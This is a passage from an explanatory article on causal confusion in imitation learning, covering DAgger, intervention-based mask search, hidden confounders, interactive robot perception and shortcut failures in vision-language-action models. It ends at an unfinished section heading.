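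Pixels make poor components, because no single pixel is the ball or the symbol. For the Atari games, de Haan and his co-authors first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that vary as independently as possible. Compression alone lowered performance somewhat. The search recovered all the performance lost to the symbol on Pong and UpNDown, and a good part of it on Enduro, compared with a clone that used the same compression on screens without the symbol. In Pong, when the researchers randomized the numbers that the search had hidden from the imitator and redrew the screen, the symbol changed but the ball and paddles stayed in place. When they randomized the same number of values picked at random, the ball and paddles changed a lot.

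Querying the expert also identified the right mask on MountainCar and Hopper, but the resulting policies got somewhat less reward than those found by running policies in the environment. On the Atari games, querying the expert didn't work at all. De Haan and his co-authors suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. This seems plausible, since a Pong player can disagree with the expert for most of a rally without harm, then lose the point through one bad move.

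The method also depends on having components that separate the real state from the previous action. In one test the researchers rotated MountainCar's three-number state so that each number mixed the two. No mask could then hide the previous action without also hiding something useful. The average reward was −145 after 30 episodes of driving and −165 after 20 questions to the expert, compared with −137 and −140 without the rotation.

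*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these were simplified tasks with a decoy added on purpose, and that the method needs access to the environment. If the designer knows that the previous action is the problem, as that paper assumes, an imitator can learn to disregard it without acting in the environment. Searching by intervention is meant for cases where nobody knows which input to disregard.

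*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the search-by-driving method to a harder task, in which a simulated robot passes a red cube from one arm to the other. Six other cubes were always on the table during training but absent in the test. The ordinary clone's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. With a mask chosen over 50 rounds of search, the success rate fell only from 96% to 82%.

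The search probably didn't find the true causes here. The mask covered 153,600 image features, and 50 results can't determine that many weights. A random mask already reached 48%, so part of the benefit came from training with masks rather than from choosing one. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether the extra cubes were on the table during the search. If they weren't, the search had already used the test conditions. Varied training did at least as well. An ordinary clone trained on demonstrations with one to six extra cubes, each number equally common, succeeded 91% of the time.

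### DAgger asks about everything

The best-known way to question an expert is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It starts with ordinary cloning. The clone then acts, and the expert gives the right action for every state it reaches. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the original recordings, trains a new policy on all of them and repeats the process.

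Ross and his co-authors explain the benefit with two bounds. If a policy errs with probability ε on the expert's states, its loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, since one early mistake may leave it in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run. If it errs with probability ε on the states it reaches itself, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and u = 1, the bounds are 100 and 0.1. But the error rate on the policy's own states may be much harder to keep small.

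In a kart-racing game, extra laps by a human expert did not improve an ordinary clone, because the laps were all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary clone kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped early, so the recordings had no examples of getting free from one. With DAgger, the clones got stuck during training, the expert supplied the correct action, and they learned to get out.

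DAgger can also fix the brake-light confusion, but it needs enough new frames for the vision rule to make fewer total mistakes than the light rule. On the original 1,000 frames, the light rule makes 50 mistakes and the vision rule 80. Each new frame with a pedestrian in the road, the light off and the answer "brake" adds one mistake to the light rule's total and, on average, 0.08 to the vision rule's. The vision rule therefore has the lower total after 33 such frames. If the original recording had a million frames and the same error rates, it would take about 32,600.

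De Haan and colleagues need far fewer answers than DAgger because they use them only to choose between existing policies. A few well-chosen answers may be enough for that, however long the recording is. In their tests, DAgger needed hundreds of answers to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But DAgger's extra answers can also teach the policy how to recover from its own mistakes. The masked policies have all learned only from states the expert visited, so if none of them can get a kart back onto the track, choosing the best mask won't help.

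Lee's drone shows that DAgger can also fall short. A planner with full knowledge of the forest labelled every state and took over when a crash threatened. After one round of 201 flights, the drone completed test missions on its own for the first time, succeeding in 21% of 180. After a second round, its success rate fell to 13%, and none of four variants trained after a third round did better than 16%. After each of the first two rounds, the drone still copied its previous command on expert frames. In states the drones had reached themselves, their commands were typically off by about 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.02 for the original clone on expert frames.

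One of the four variants could see neither the previous command nor the measured velocity. It stopped copying, but it matched the expert much less closely and did not complete more missions. A pilot probably needs to know the velocity, so hiding it probably removes a real cause of the expert's actions along with a shortcut. Lee trained each variant only once, so the differences between them may be partly luck.

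### Choosing from a recording

An agent may be able to get some of the benefits of asking questions without acting. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Gupta, Rudner and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. Instead of drawing examples at random, as is normal for such agents, they drew more of the examples on which the agent made large errors, or on which several copies of its value-estimating network disagreed. Disagreement guides the choice of examples much as it guided de Haan's questions, except that the agent can only look up cases that somebody has already recorded.

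In their traffic simulation, a tile lit up whenever the vehicle in front had stopped. Following the tile instead of the traffic light was the right choice in 98% of the data. With random draws, the agent needed four times as many training steps as an agent that never saw the tile. With selective draws, it learned about as fast as that agent. Recorded cases in which the tile was lit but the expert drove on ranked near the 98th percentile for disagreement, so the method picked out the cases that expose the false cue.

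A second test, in mazes, concerns goals as well as causes. The target was in the top right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in another 200. Agents trained on random draws from these episodes could find their way through hard mazes to the corner even when the target was elsewhere, a failure that Langosco et al. call goal misgeneralization. Agents trained on selective draws reached the same performance in half the steps, but the final rewards were similar. The 200 episodes were distinguishing situations, and they came with rewards. If the recording had contained only corner episodes, no way of drawing from it would have revealed that the goal was the target rather than the corner.

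In Enduro, with the previous action shown on screen, selective draws raised the best reward by about 40%. Selective draws from 70% of the data also beat random draws from all of it, so at least part of the confusion came from how the agent used its data rather than from gaps in the data. But the researchers chose Enduro after trying 20 Atari games, and only a few of those games showed this kind of confusion, so displaying the previous action is evidently not always harmful.

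### What the reward has to supply

De Haan's search by driving corrects the imitator only if the reward matches the goal, because the search keeps whichever mask earns the most reward. If the car were rewarded for the distance it covered in ten minutes, a policy that couldn't see pedestrians might well earn more than one that stopped for them. The search would then hide the pedestrians, as it hid the light, because doing so increased the reward. It would have correctly learned which inputs raise the reward, but the car would be more dangerous than before.

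A sound reward isn't enough either if the test episodes never separate the intended goal from a proxy. For example, if the search were run in mazes where the target was always in the top right corner, a mask that hid the target would result in the same reward as one that showed it, so reward couldn't be used to choose between them.

Needing a reward is awkward for an imitation method because, as Chen and colleagues note, people often turn to imitation when a reward is hard to define. The requirement is less of a burden here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the imitator has already learned the skill from demonstrations and the search needs only one number per episode for a few dozen episodes. A person could watch the runs and score them by hand. Querying the expert instead requires no reward, but that version failed on the Atari games.

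## When more demonstrations are enough and when hidden information defeats them

An imitator may need neither a reward nor an expert's answers if it can observe everything the expert observed. In that case, Spencer and colleagues argue, nothing truly confounds the expert's actions, and the failures that de Haan and colleagues blamed on causal confusion come from too little data or too weak a model. A state s and an action a are unconfounded if

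P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s)

which means that an experimenter who set the state would see the same responses as somebody who only watched. De Haan's confounder was the previous state and action. But the recordings include both, so a learner can take them into account, just as a weather column would let a passive learner work out the effect of shorts on ice cream purchases.

The dashboard-light example fits this diagnosis. The light predicted the driver's braking better than the road did only because the program sometimes misread the road. If the program saw the road perfectly, a rule based on the road would make no mistakes, and ordinary behavioral cloning would learn it without anyone covering the dashboard.

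The argument assumes unlimited data covering every relevant situation, which is hard to obtain because experts avoid the situations that clones get into. For example, a driver who brakes in time never records a pedestrian one metre from the bumper with the brake light off. Both sides agree that the clone relies on a cue that its own mistakes corrupt, but they disagree about how to fix this. If the problem is covariate shift, a learner may be able to correct for the shift without questioning an expert or testing which inputs matter.

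### When a simulator can replace the expert

How much help the learner needs depends on whether its model can reproduce the expert's policy and whether the expert ever visits the states the learner will reach. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, including an easy one and a hard one. In the easy regime, the model can match the expert exactly, so enough demonstrations drive its error rate ε to zero. In the hard regime, it can't, and the learner's mistakes lead to states the expert never visits. The excess loss over T steps can then grow as T²ε, and reducing it to the order of Tε requires an expert who says what to do in those states, as in DAgger.

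The "Goldilocks" regime lies between these. The model is again imperfect, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. A simulator and the old recordings can then replace the expert. The last column of the table uses T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and C = 20, and again sets u, the most harm that one wrong action can do, to 1.

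| Regime | Method | Bound on excess loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Cloning with enough data | 0 | 0 |
| Goldilocks | Cloning | uCTε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | 2 |
| Goldilocks | Cloning corrected with a simulator | uTε | 0.1 |
| Hard | Cloning | T²ε | 100 |
| Hard | Questions to an expert | uTε | 0.1 |

The correction reweights the recordings. The simulator shows which states the current clone reaches, and each recorded example then counts in proportion to

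w(s) = ρ_clone(s) / ρ_expert(s)

where ρ is the frequency of state s. Suppose the driver in the dashboard example has a reason to brake in half of 1,000 frames. The clone follows the light and so never brakes, but assume that it meets reasons to brake just as often.

| Frame | Driver's recording | Clone driving | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to brake, light on | 475 | 0 | 0 |
| Reason to brake, light off | 25 | 500 | 20 |
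| Clear road, light on | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear road, light off | 475 | 500 | 1.05 |

Of the light rule's 50 mistakes, 25 now count 20 times each, for a total of 500. The other 25 have zero weight because the light never comes on while the clone drives. The road rule's mistakes still total 80, so the correction selects the road rule without asking the driver any new questions. The new policy reaches different states, so the method runs the simulator again, adds the newly weighted mistakes to the old ones and repeats. The clone's own driving contributes only a record of the states it reaches, which is enough in this example.

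The weights are estimates, and errors in them loosen the bound. The weights also can't help with a state that is missing from the recordings. Spencer and colleagues show that if a single wrong action makes recovery impossible, the loss can grow as T²ε for every method, including those that query an expert.

Their experiments support the objection better than the correction. Plain clones trained on 25 expert runs came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks. On MountainCar, the expert averaged −99.6, the clone −107.8, and a clone that also received the previous action −105.4. That extra input had badly hurt de Haan's clones on the same task, and Spencer and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger optimization and different networks. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the extra input lowered the clone's average from 5,349 to 4,451, though the results varied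 widely. Plain cloning left so little to improve that these tasks couldn't show whether reweighting helps, and the researchers called for harder ones. The failure of Lee's cloned drone suggests that such tasks are not hard to find.

### Larger models that rely more on the screen

If the objection is right, cloned policies should become less confused as models and datasets grow. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested this on video games, starting with a toy version of the brake-light problem. A small network received five inputs: whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake had been on in the previous step, and three random distractors. It learned from a driver who braked exactly when there was an obstacle. The researchers measured

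c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that braked for the obstacle with probability 0.9 and for the light with probability 0.1 would score log 9, or about 2.2, while a perfect policy would score infinity.

All the networks with nonlinear layers learned an approximately correct policy, and deeper ones learned it faster. A linear network made no progress, although a linear policy can solve the task. Fitting a linear network to such data is normally a convex problem, so the network should eventually learn the policy, and it probably just learns slowly. The toy problem belongs to the easy regime because the obstacle was in the network's input, and the network only had to learn to use it. More training was enough to solve the problem without interventions.

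For full-scale models, Yue and colleagues collected more than 8,300 hours of human play in a range of 3D games, or about 600 million image-action pairs. To study scale, they trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of a fixed subset of about 7,000 hours, or 500 million frames. The models received the player's previous actions as well as the screen because this made their play more human-like, but it also let them copy the last action and ignore the game.

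To measure copying, the researchers replaced each frame, with probability one half, by a frame from a different scene of the same game. They left the recorded actions alone and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

score = Σ KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) )

Here f is the model, a is the recorded actions, o is the original frames, õ is the altered frames, and the sum is over many stretches of play. The score rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames.

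This is good evidence that scale reduces copying, but weaker evidence that the models learned the right causes, because a model that fired at every red object would also depend heavily on the screen. The score even kept rising after models had begun to overfit. Actual play improved less. The smallest model took 41.1 seconds on average to finish a loop in a hovercraft game and the largest took 36.8, though human judges preferred the larger models' play. Returns also diminish as data grows, since the curve fitted for the largest model implies that each doubling removes about 15% of the prediction loss that more data could still remove.

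Some of the gap between good prediction and poor play came from differences in image processing. The recordings had gone through video compression, unlike the live game, and the training and playing programs shrank images with different functions whose results looked identical to the eye. Both differences changed the models' outputs. A clone that predicts well but plays badly is therefore not necessarily causally confused.

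The training data also included human corrections of trained policies, much as in DAgger. When a policy got stuck or behaved oddly, a human player took over, steered it back to a normal situation and returned control. The human's actions during these corrections made up less than 1% of the annotated data, but a small share can matter if it covers situations that ordinary play never reaches. The finished models' performance therefore can't be credited to recordings alone.

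### Mistaking a choice for evidence

More demonstrations don't help if the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show the expert's choices and what was in the boxes, but not what the expert had been told.

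When the model watches the expert, it gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize until the expert opens box 1, and then correctly predicts a prize with certainty. When the model chooses for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it then updates on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picks, although the true chance is still 50%.

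Let θ stand for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the agent observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

The upper formula treats the action as an observation, and the lower one treats it as an intervention. They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. This factor is evidence when an informed expert made the choice, but not when the model did, so the model can learn from the effects of its own actions but not from having chosen them. Without the factor, the probability stays at 50% until the box is open, and finding a frog then proves that the prize is in the other box.

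In a longer example, the error grows with each loss. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by playing machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine, so the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also counts that choice as evidence for machine 3, because an expert would be six times as likely to play it if it were the best. Together, the two factors double the odds in favour of machine 3 over each of the others, and its probability rises to 33%. Every further loss on machine 3 doubles those odds again.

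Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of a model that conditioned on its own choices and three of a model that treated its choices as interventions. In one run, the first model played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It also settled on a bad machine in another run. The second model tried several machines in all three of its runs and was mostly playing the best one by the end.

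The hidden fact can also be a user's intention. If a language model guesses the intention and then conditions on its own reply as if an informed person had written it, it will treat the guess as confirmed. The error therefore concerns the intended goal as well as the state of the world. It should be small if the conversation makes the intention clear. Ortega and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning normally avoids this error because it treats actions as the agent's own choices, not as evidence about the hidden fact.

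### Training on the agent's choices and the expert's answers

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose requires an expert who knows θ during training. The agent, which doesn't know θ, predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. The environment responds to the agent's action. The expert then reveals the action ā that they would have taken, and the agent's loss is

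ℓ = −log P(ā)

The agent is penalized only for giving a low probability to the expert's action, not for the action it took. The researchers call this counterfactual teaching because nobody carried out the expert's action. For observations they use factual teaching, which penalizes the agent for giving a low probability to what actually happened.

In the box example, the agent finds a frog about half the time, whichever box it opens, so it learns that its own choice is not evidence of where the prize is. It could not learn this from the expert's recordings, which contain no frogs.

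This procedure closely resembles DAgger, but it corrects the bias from hidden information, which remains even if the model is arbitrarily flexible and the recordings are unlimited. DAgger addresses the clone's own prediction errors, so it helps less as the clone's predictions improve.

Recordings alone can't supply the expert's answers. If a recorded expert played machine 2 and the agent picks machine 3, the recording doesn't show what machine 3 would have paid. Switching to another recording that starts with machine 3 doesn't help, because a different machine may have been best in that recording. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem and thought a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden information could be.

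### When the imitator can do without the hidden information

Hidden information can defeat even an imitator that acts only once and never updates. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a program that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver can see.

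In a simplified version, the traffic and the light each take one of two values, independently and with equal probability, and the right choice is to accelerate exactly when the values match. The driver always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. In the footage, the driver accelerates half of the time in either kind of traffic, so a perfect clone chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. Neither more footage nor trial and error would raise that average without another sensor, because every policy based only on the traffic earns 0.5.

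Other hidden information is harmless. If the driver reacted to the tail light but the light made no difference to which action was best, those reactions would amount to noise, and a clone could match the driver's average reward by reproducing the noise. Zhang and colleagues prove a general rule, the π-backdoor criterion. Draw the causal diagram and delete the arrows that lead out of the action X. Imitation is possible if and only if some set Z of the imitator's inputs then satisfies

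(Y ⊥ X | Z)

where Y is the reward and ⊥ means that Z blocks every remaining connection between Y and X. In other words, once Z is known, the expert's action gives no clue to the reward apart from the action's own effects. The imitator should then copy P(x | z). If no such set exists, at least one world that fits the diagram is impossible to imitate. As *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) notes, a designer has to check only one set, which contains every available input that is a direct or indirect cause of the action or the reward.

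The rule excludes some inputs that help with prediction. In another version of the highway example, the footage also shows whether a car on the left is braking. That car reacts to the hidden tail light and to the weather, which also affects the reward. If the car brakes while the tail light is off, bad weather is the likely reason. So among recordings in which that car brakes, the driver's action is correlated with the weather, because it reflects the tail light. The clone's action isn't, so the relation between action and reward changes when the clone takes over. In simulation, a clone that ignored the car on the left reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.002, while a clone that used every input was off by 0.29. De Haan's warning sign, a clone that does worse with more information, appears here too, but here unlimited data wouldn't remove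 the problem.

Imitation can succeed even when the diagram alone doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the reward depends only on the distance between the cars, which the footage shows, and the driver keeps a safe distance 80% of the time. If the imitator can work out from the recordings that accelerating leads to a safe distance 60% of the time and holding back 90%, it can match the driver's results by holding back two-thirds of the time, because 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8. This works even if the driver held back at a different rate.

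An imitator can match an expert's results without knowing the reward or learning the expert's goal. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a driver who accelerates 90% of the time and earns an unknown amount α whenever they do. A clone that accelerates 90% of the time earns 0.9α, as the driver does, whatever α is. To do better than the expert, the imitator needs some knowledge of the reward. Bareinboim and colleagues extend the diagram-based approach to inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and then maximizes it.

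### Imitation when the wind changes

Driving takes many actions, and each affects what the later ones can achieve. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to this case by starting with the last action and working backwards, choosing a suitable set of inputs for each action. In a thousand-step episode, the diagram has thousands of variables and the sets of inputs keep growing. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) makes the calculation practical by assuming that hidden influences last only a few steps and that the causal structure repeats. The method solves a short diagram exactly, then reuses the result at successive points throughout the episode.

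They tested this on simulated robots in mazes. In one task, a four-legged "ant" walks in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. During training, the compass reading helps predict the expert's turns. The diagram marks it as an input to ignore because it affects neither the robot's movement nor the reward. In the other task, a humanoid robot walks during earth tremors, which disturb a vibration sensor.

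Tagor and colleagues compared four imitation methods, each with and without the misleading sensor. In cloning, the robot learns only from the recordings. In GAIL, which de Haan also tested, and the newer SQIL and IQ-Learn, it also practises in the maze. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's recorded steps and 0 for each of the robot's own. IQ-Learn infers a reward from the expert's behaviour. The table shows the percentage of successful runs after the wind or tremors had changed.

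| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Cloning without the sensor | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| GAIL without the sensor | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 |
| SQIL without the sensor | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| IQ-Learn without the sensor | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Best of the four with the sensor | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

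Practice alone didn't prevent the confusion. With the compass among their inputs, the three methods that practised in the ant mazes failed as completely as cloning did. They had practised in the same wind conditions as the expert, where following the compass worked, so they had no evidence against following it. Without the compass, practice often helped. In the large ant maze, the cloned robot tended to drift off the expert's route and couldn't recover, while SQIL and IQ-Learn did better because they had also learned from their own attempts.

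The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of hidden information alone. In the tail-light example, the clone does badly even if nothing changes after training. Here, the robots that used the misleading sensor did about as well as the others until the wind or tremors changed, so the change caused the drop in performance. The imitator also did not have access to the ant's true orientation, so the strict condition for perfect imitation did not hold. The good results show that an approximation can be enough.

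The method requires the designer to know the causal diagram already. A designer who left the wind out of the diagram would have kept the compass, and the robots' performance in training would not have revealed the mistake.

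## What robots learn by touching and moving things

Touching or moving an object can reveal information that a recording of it untouched doesn't contain. No number of photographs of a closed box will show whether it is full, but a robot can find out by pushing it. Roboticists call this interactive perception. Bohg, Hausman and colleagues (2016) credit it with two benefits in *Interactive Perception*. First, applying force produces motion, sound and resistance that would not otherwise exist. Second, the same action in the same surroundings keeps producing similar sensations, so a robot that knows what it did can interpret what it then sees and feels.

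### What a push adds to a picture

Suppose someone shoves a box across a table. A shove with impulse J (force multiplied by time) gives a box of mass m a speed of J/m, and friction stops it after a distance

d = J² / (2μgm²)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.2 and g rounded to 10 m/s², an impulse of 1 newton-second sends a half-kilogram box one metre. An impulse of 2 newton-seconds sends a one-kilogram box the same distance at the same speed. The two boxes would move identically on video, so an onlooker couldn't tell which was heavier. A robot that gave the shove itself would know J and could work out m.

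Bohg and colleagues give a similar example with a ball, in which the onlooker has to allow for every force the person might have used. The onlooker lacks only a measurement of the force, though. If the video came with readings from a sensor in the person's glove, a passive learner could do the same calculation as a robot that acts, which gets this information automatically. Animals may need more than this information, since in an experiment by Held and Hein only the kittens that controlled their own movement learned to guide themselves by sight.

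Joints are just as hard to see. If two Lego bricks are pressed together and fixed to a table, a robot can't easily tell from camera images how many bricks there are or how they are connected, even from other angles. Watching a person lift the top brick shows that there are two, but a sliding joint would also allow that straight upward motion. When the robot does the lifting, it feels the brick resist and then come free, which rules out a sliding joint.

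### Finding objects by moving them

Even the boundaries between objects can be hard to see, since a striped mug may look like several objects and two white plates may look like one. In *Learning Instance Segmentation by Interaction*, Pathak, Shentu and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm move objects and find their boundaries by treating pixels that moved together as part of the same object.

The arm worked at a table with four to eight objects on it. Passive training had already taught its network to guess roughly which groups of pixels were objects. The robot picked one of these guesses at random, tried to grasp whatever was there and put it down somewhere else. It then compared pictures from before and after the grasp. If more than 1,000 connected pixels near the grasp had changed, it saved them as the outline of an object. Otherwise it saved the guess as an example of background. Training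 on these examples improved the network's guesses, which the robot then tested the same way.

The robot made more than 50,000 such attempts. At an average of three a minute, this took over 11 days of continuous work, but nobody had to label the results for training. The standard systems of the time learned first from a million labelled photographs and then from human-drawn outlines of more than 700,000 objects.

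The labels a robot makes for itself can be wrong. Picking up one object may nudge its neighbour, and the robot records the two as one. It can also label a real object as background after a failed grasp, or label a moving shadow as an object. Pathak and colleagues therefore required the network's outlines to overlap with the recorded ones only up to a threshold. They hoped the errors would differ from one example to the next while the true outlines stayed the same. This seems reasonable for shadows and nudges, but the threshold wouldn't help if the robot always moved a cup together with its saucer.

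Other researchers changed which experiments the robot performed. Random pokes mostly hit empty space, so the robot in *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016) aimed each poke at a random point on an object, with a random direction and length. It could run day and night without supervision, though objects sometimes flipped over during a poke and moved the wrong way. In *Self-Supervised Unseen Object Instance Segmentation via Long-Term Robot Interaction* (2023), a robot kept pushing objects and tracked their motion through the whole video. It could then label every object in the scene, while earlier systems labelled only the one they had just moved.

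*Kinematically-Informed Interactive Perception* (Venkataraman, Griffin and Corso, 2019) compared self-generated data with passive data directly, but on a very small scale. A robot picked up objects and turned each one in front of a depth camera to build a 3D model. One network learned about shapes from an existing library of 3D models, then matched each test object to the most similar one the robot had handled. Another learned only from the models the robot had built. On five household objects, each network got four right. On five Lego structures, the self-trained network got two or three right, and the library-trained network got none to two.

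This is weak evidence that the robot's own data helped. Each network had one attempt per object, and increasing the grips per structure from one to 16 didn't improve the results. The self-trained network had also learned its features from copies of the test structures, while the other network had learned its features from different objects. Passive training on models of the same structures might have worked equally well.

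### Robots that follow a word to the wrong object

Most current work on general-purpose robots relies far more on demonstrations than on robots poking objects themselves. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further by behavioural cloning on recordings of robots doing tasks. Causal confusion recurs here in a new form, because the recordings may not show whether the instruction or the scene determined the action.

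*APT* (2026) explains why such a model may learn to ignore its instructions. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and suppose that the image nearly determines the instruction. Then

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the model has seen the image. H(ℓ | v) is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction, and ε is a small number. If 99 of every 100 recordings of a kitchen come with one instruction and the last with another, ε is about 0.08 bits. With two equally common instructions, ε would be 1 bit. When ε is small, a policy that ignores language loses very little accuracy and is simpler to learn. Consistent with this, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that models still did well on LIBERO, a standard benchmark, without any instruction.

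*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three models on combinations of instruction and layout that they had not seen in training, although they had seen all the objects and positions. Each instruction gave the position or colour of the object to grasp, which was either the upper or the lower of two. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model grasped the right object.

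| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6 scored 5% on colours, while a model that didn't understand colour words at all would be right about half the time. In training, "red" had always gone with a downward movement, and the model still moved down when the red object was at the top. Linking words directly to movements also explains its perfect score on positions, because "top" requires an upward movement in every layout and the model can get it right without using the image. Being-H0.5 more often just took the upper object, which was the red one.

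Another test in the same study closely resembles the dashboard-light example. In every training episode, the robot began with two burgers on the table, packed one and then packed the fries. When the researchers started an episode with only one burger, the models went straight for the fries. During training, a single burger on the table had been a sign that the first step was done, and the models treated it as the reason to start the second.

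A model can also have the right information and fail to act on it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved objects away from their usual places and found that six models still mostly reached for those places. For π0.5, they also measured attention, the weight a network gives to one part of its input while processing another. The object's name directed π0.5's attention to the object's new position, even though the arm usually went to the old one.

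The instruction can affect π0.5's arm directly or through image features that combine the words with the picture. In 200 episodes with moved objects, the unaltered model reached the right object 29 times. It reached the right object 64 times when the researchers blocked the direct route, and never when they blocked the route through the image. In familiar scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because both routes directed the arm to the same place.

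Zhang, Li and their co-authors then strengthened the image route and weakened the direct one while the model was running. On a larger test with moved objects, this raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. Letting the robot experiment to find out where things are would have added little, because the model already had that information. Practice with a reward might still have helped, by making the image route control the arm more often.

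### Changing the data or the loss

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PERTURBOT*, traced one failure to the fact that demonstrations nearly always succeed. In the recordings, a robot closes its gripper and then lifts, so a model learns to lift after closing even when the gripper is empty. Let d be the decision about what to do next and e the evidence from the camera. The evidence can't tell the model more about the decision than there is to know:

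I(d; e) ≤ H(d)

If a lift always follows, H(d) is zero, and no number of similar recordings will teach the model to check its grasp.

The researchers changed the training data by inserting distracting objects into the wrist-camera pictures, writing more detailed instructions, and adding recordings of random movements and failed attempts, each labelled with what the robot had actually done. They tested the results on a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container. All figures are percentages.

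| Training data | Tasks completed | Reached for a distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42 | 68 | 82 |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| With random and failed movements | 56 | 64 | 44 |
| With all three changes | 84 | 20 | 24 |

Training on the random and failed movements comes closest to learning from practice. Adding the same amount of successful recordings instead left the rate of empty lifts at 80%, so the improvement came from the recordings' content rather than their length. But this training can't replace practice because, as Liu, Sima and colleagues point out, relabelling can't create a recovery that nobody recorded.

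Other researchers changed the loss instead of the demonstrations. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained models on two tasks, each recorded from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. The model π0 never completed the task in the instruction, and in 99% of attempts it went for the task that matched the camera angle. The researchers then added a small classifier that predicted the task from the image features, and trained the image features to make the classifier fail. This made the image features an unreliable guide to the task, so the model relied more on the instruction. π0's success rate with swapped angles rose to 48%, and it no longer went for the task that matched the camera angle.

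The same method was less reliable with π0.5, where one of three training runs kept the shortcut and success with the familiar angles fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers also chose the strength of the extra loss partly by looking at results with swapped angles, which a designer couldn't do without knowing what would change. A smaller model, SmolVLA, trained on the same recordings, never followed the camera angle even without the extra loss, so the data alone don't determine whether a model picks up a shortcut.

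In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to separate the content of a scene from factors such as viewpoint and lighting. The policy then had to predict the future content before choosing an action. In a similar test with swapped views, success rose from zero to 58%. On a broader set of visual changes, the method averaged 69.1%, compared with 57.7% for the best earlier model. The lead came entirely from camera changes and image noise, and the earlier model did better when the lighting or background changed. *LangForce* (2026) uses a different loss, which contrasts predictions made with the instruction and predictions made from the image alone.

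These methods don't need a robot to try anything, so they are safe and use few resources, but somebody has to decide in advance what the model should ignore. De Haan's search by intervention could find the misleading input without anyone identifying it first, because a policy that relied on that input earned less reward.

### Letting the robot practise

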